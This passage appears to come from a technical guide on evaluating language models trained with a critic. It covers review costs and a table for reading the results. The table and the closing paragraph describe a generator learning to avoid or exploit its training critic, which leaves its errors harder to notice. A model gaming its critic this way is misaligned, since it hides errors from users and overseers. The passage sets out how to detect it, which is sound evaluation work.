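wrong answers from each model. If both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, the developer has to run about 3,850 questions to find them. Reviewing 770 wrong answers and as many right ones at ten minutes each takes about 257 hours. Comparing the two models on the same questions may reduce the number somewhat. A held-out critic can do a first pass at much lower cost, though people may notice different errors.

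The developer can then interpret the results by comparing the critic's version with the control.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More tasks solved, with honesty and harm unchanged at equal accuracy and errors as easy to notice | The critic added capability, and users benefit because there are fewer errors |
| Better honesty or less harm at equal accuracy | The critic improved outcomes beyond what capability explains |
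| More tasks solved, but errors harder to notice | Users are better off only if (1 − A)(1 − d) has fallen and the hidden errors are no more serious |
| The training critic finds few errors, but the held-out critic finds many | The generator has probably learned to avoid the training critic's objections |

Developers should repeat each training run with different random seeds, because a difference of one or two points between single runs may be chance. They also need to repeat the test when they train for longer, since a generator may not learn to exploit its critic until well after the first results look good.
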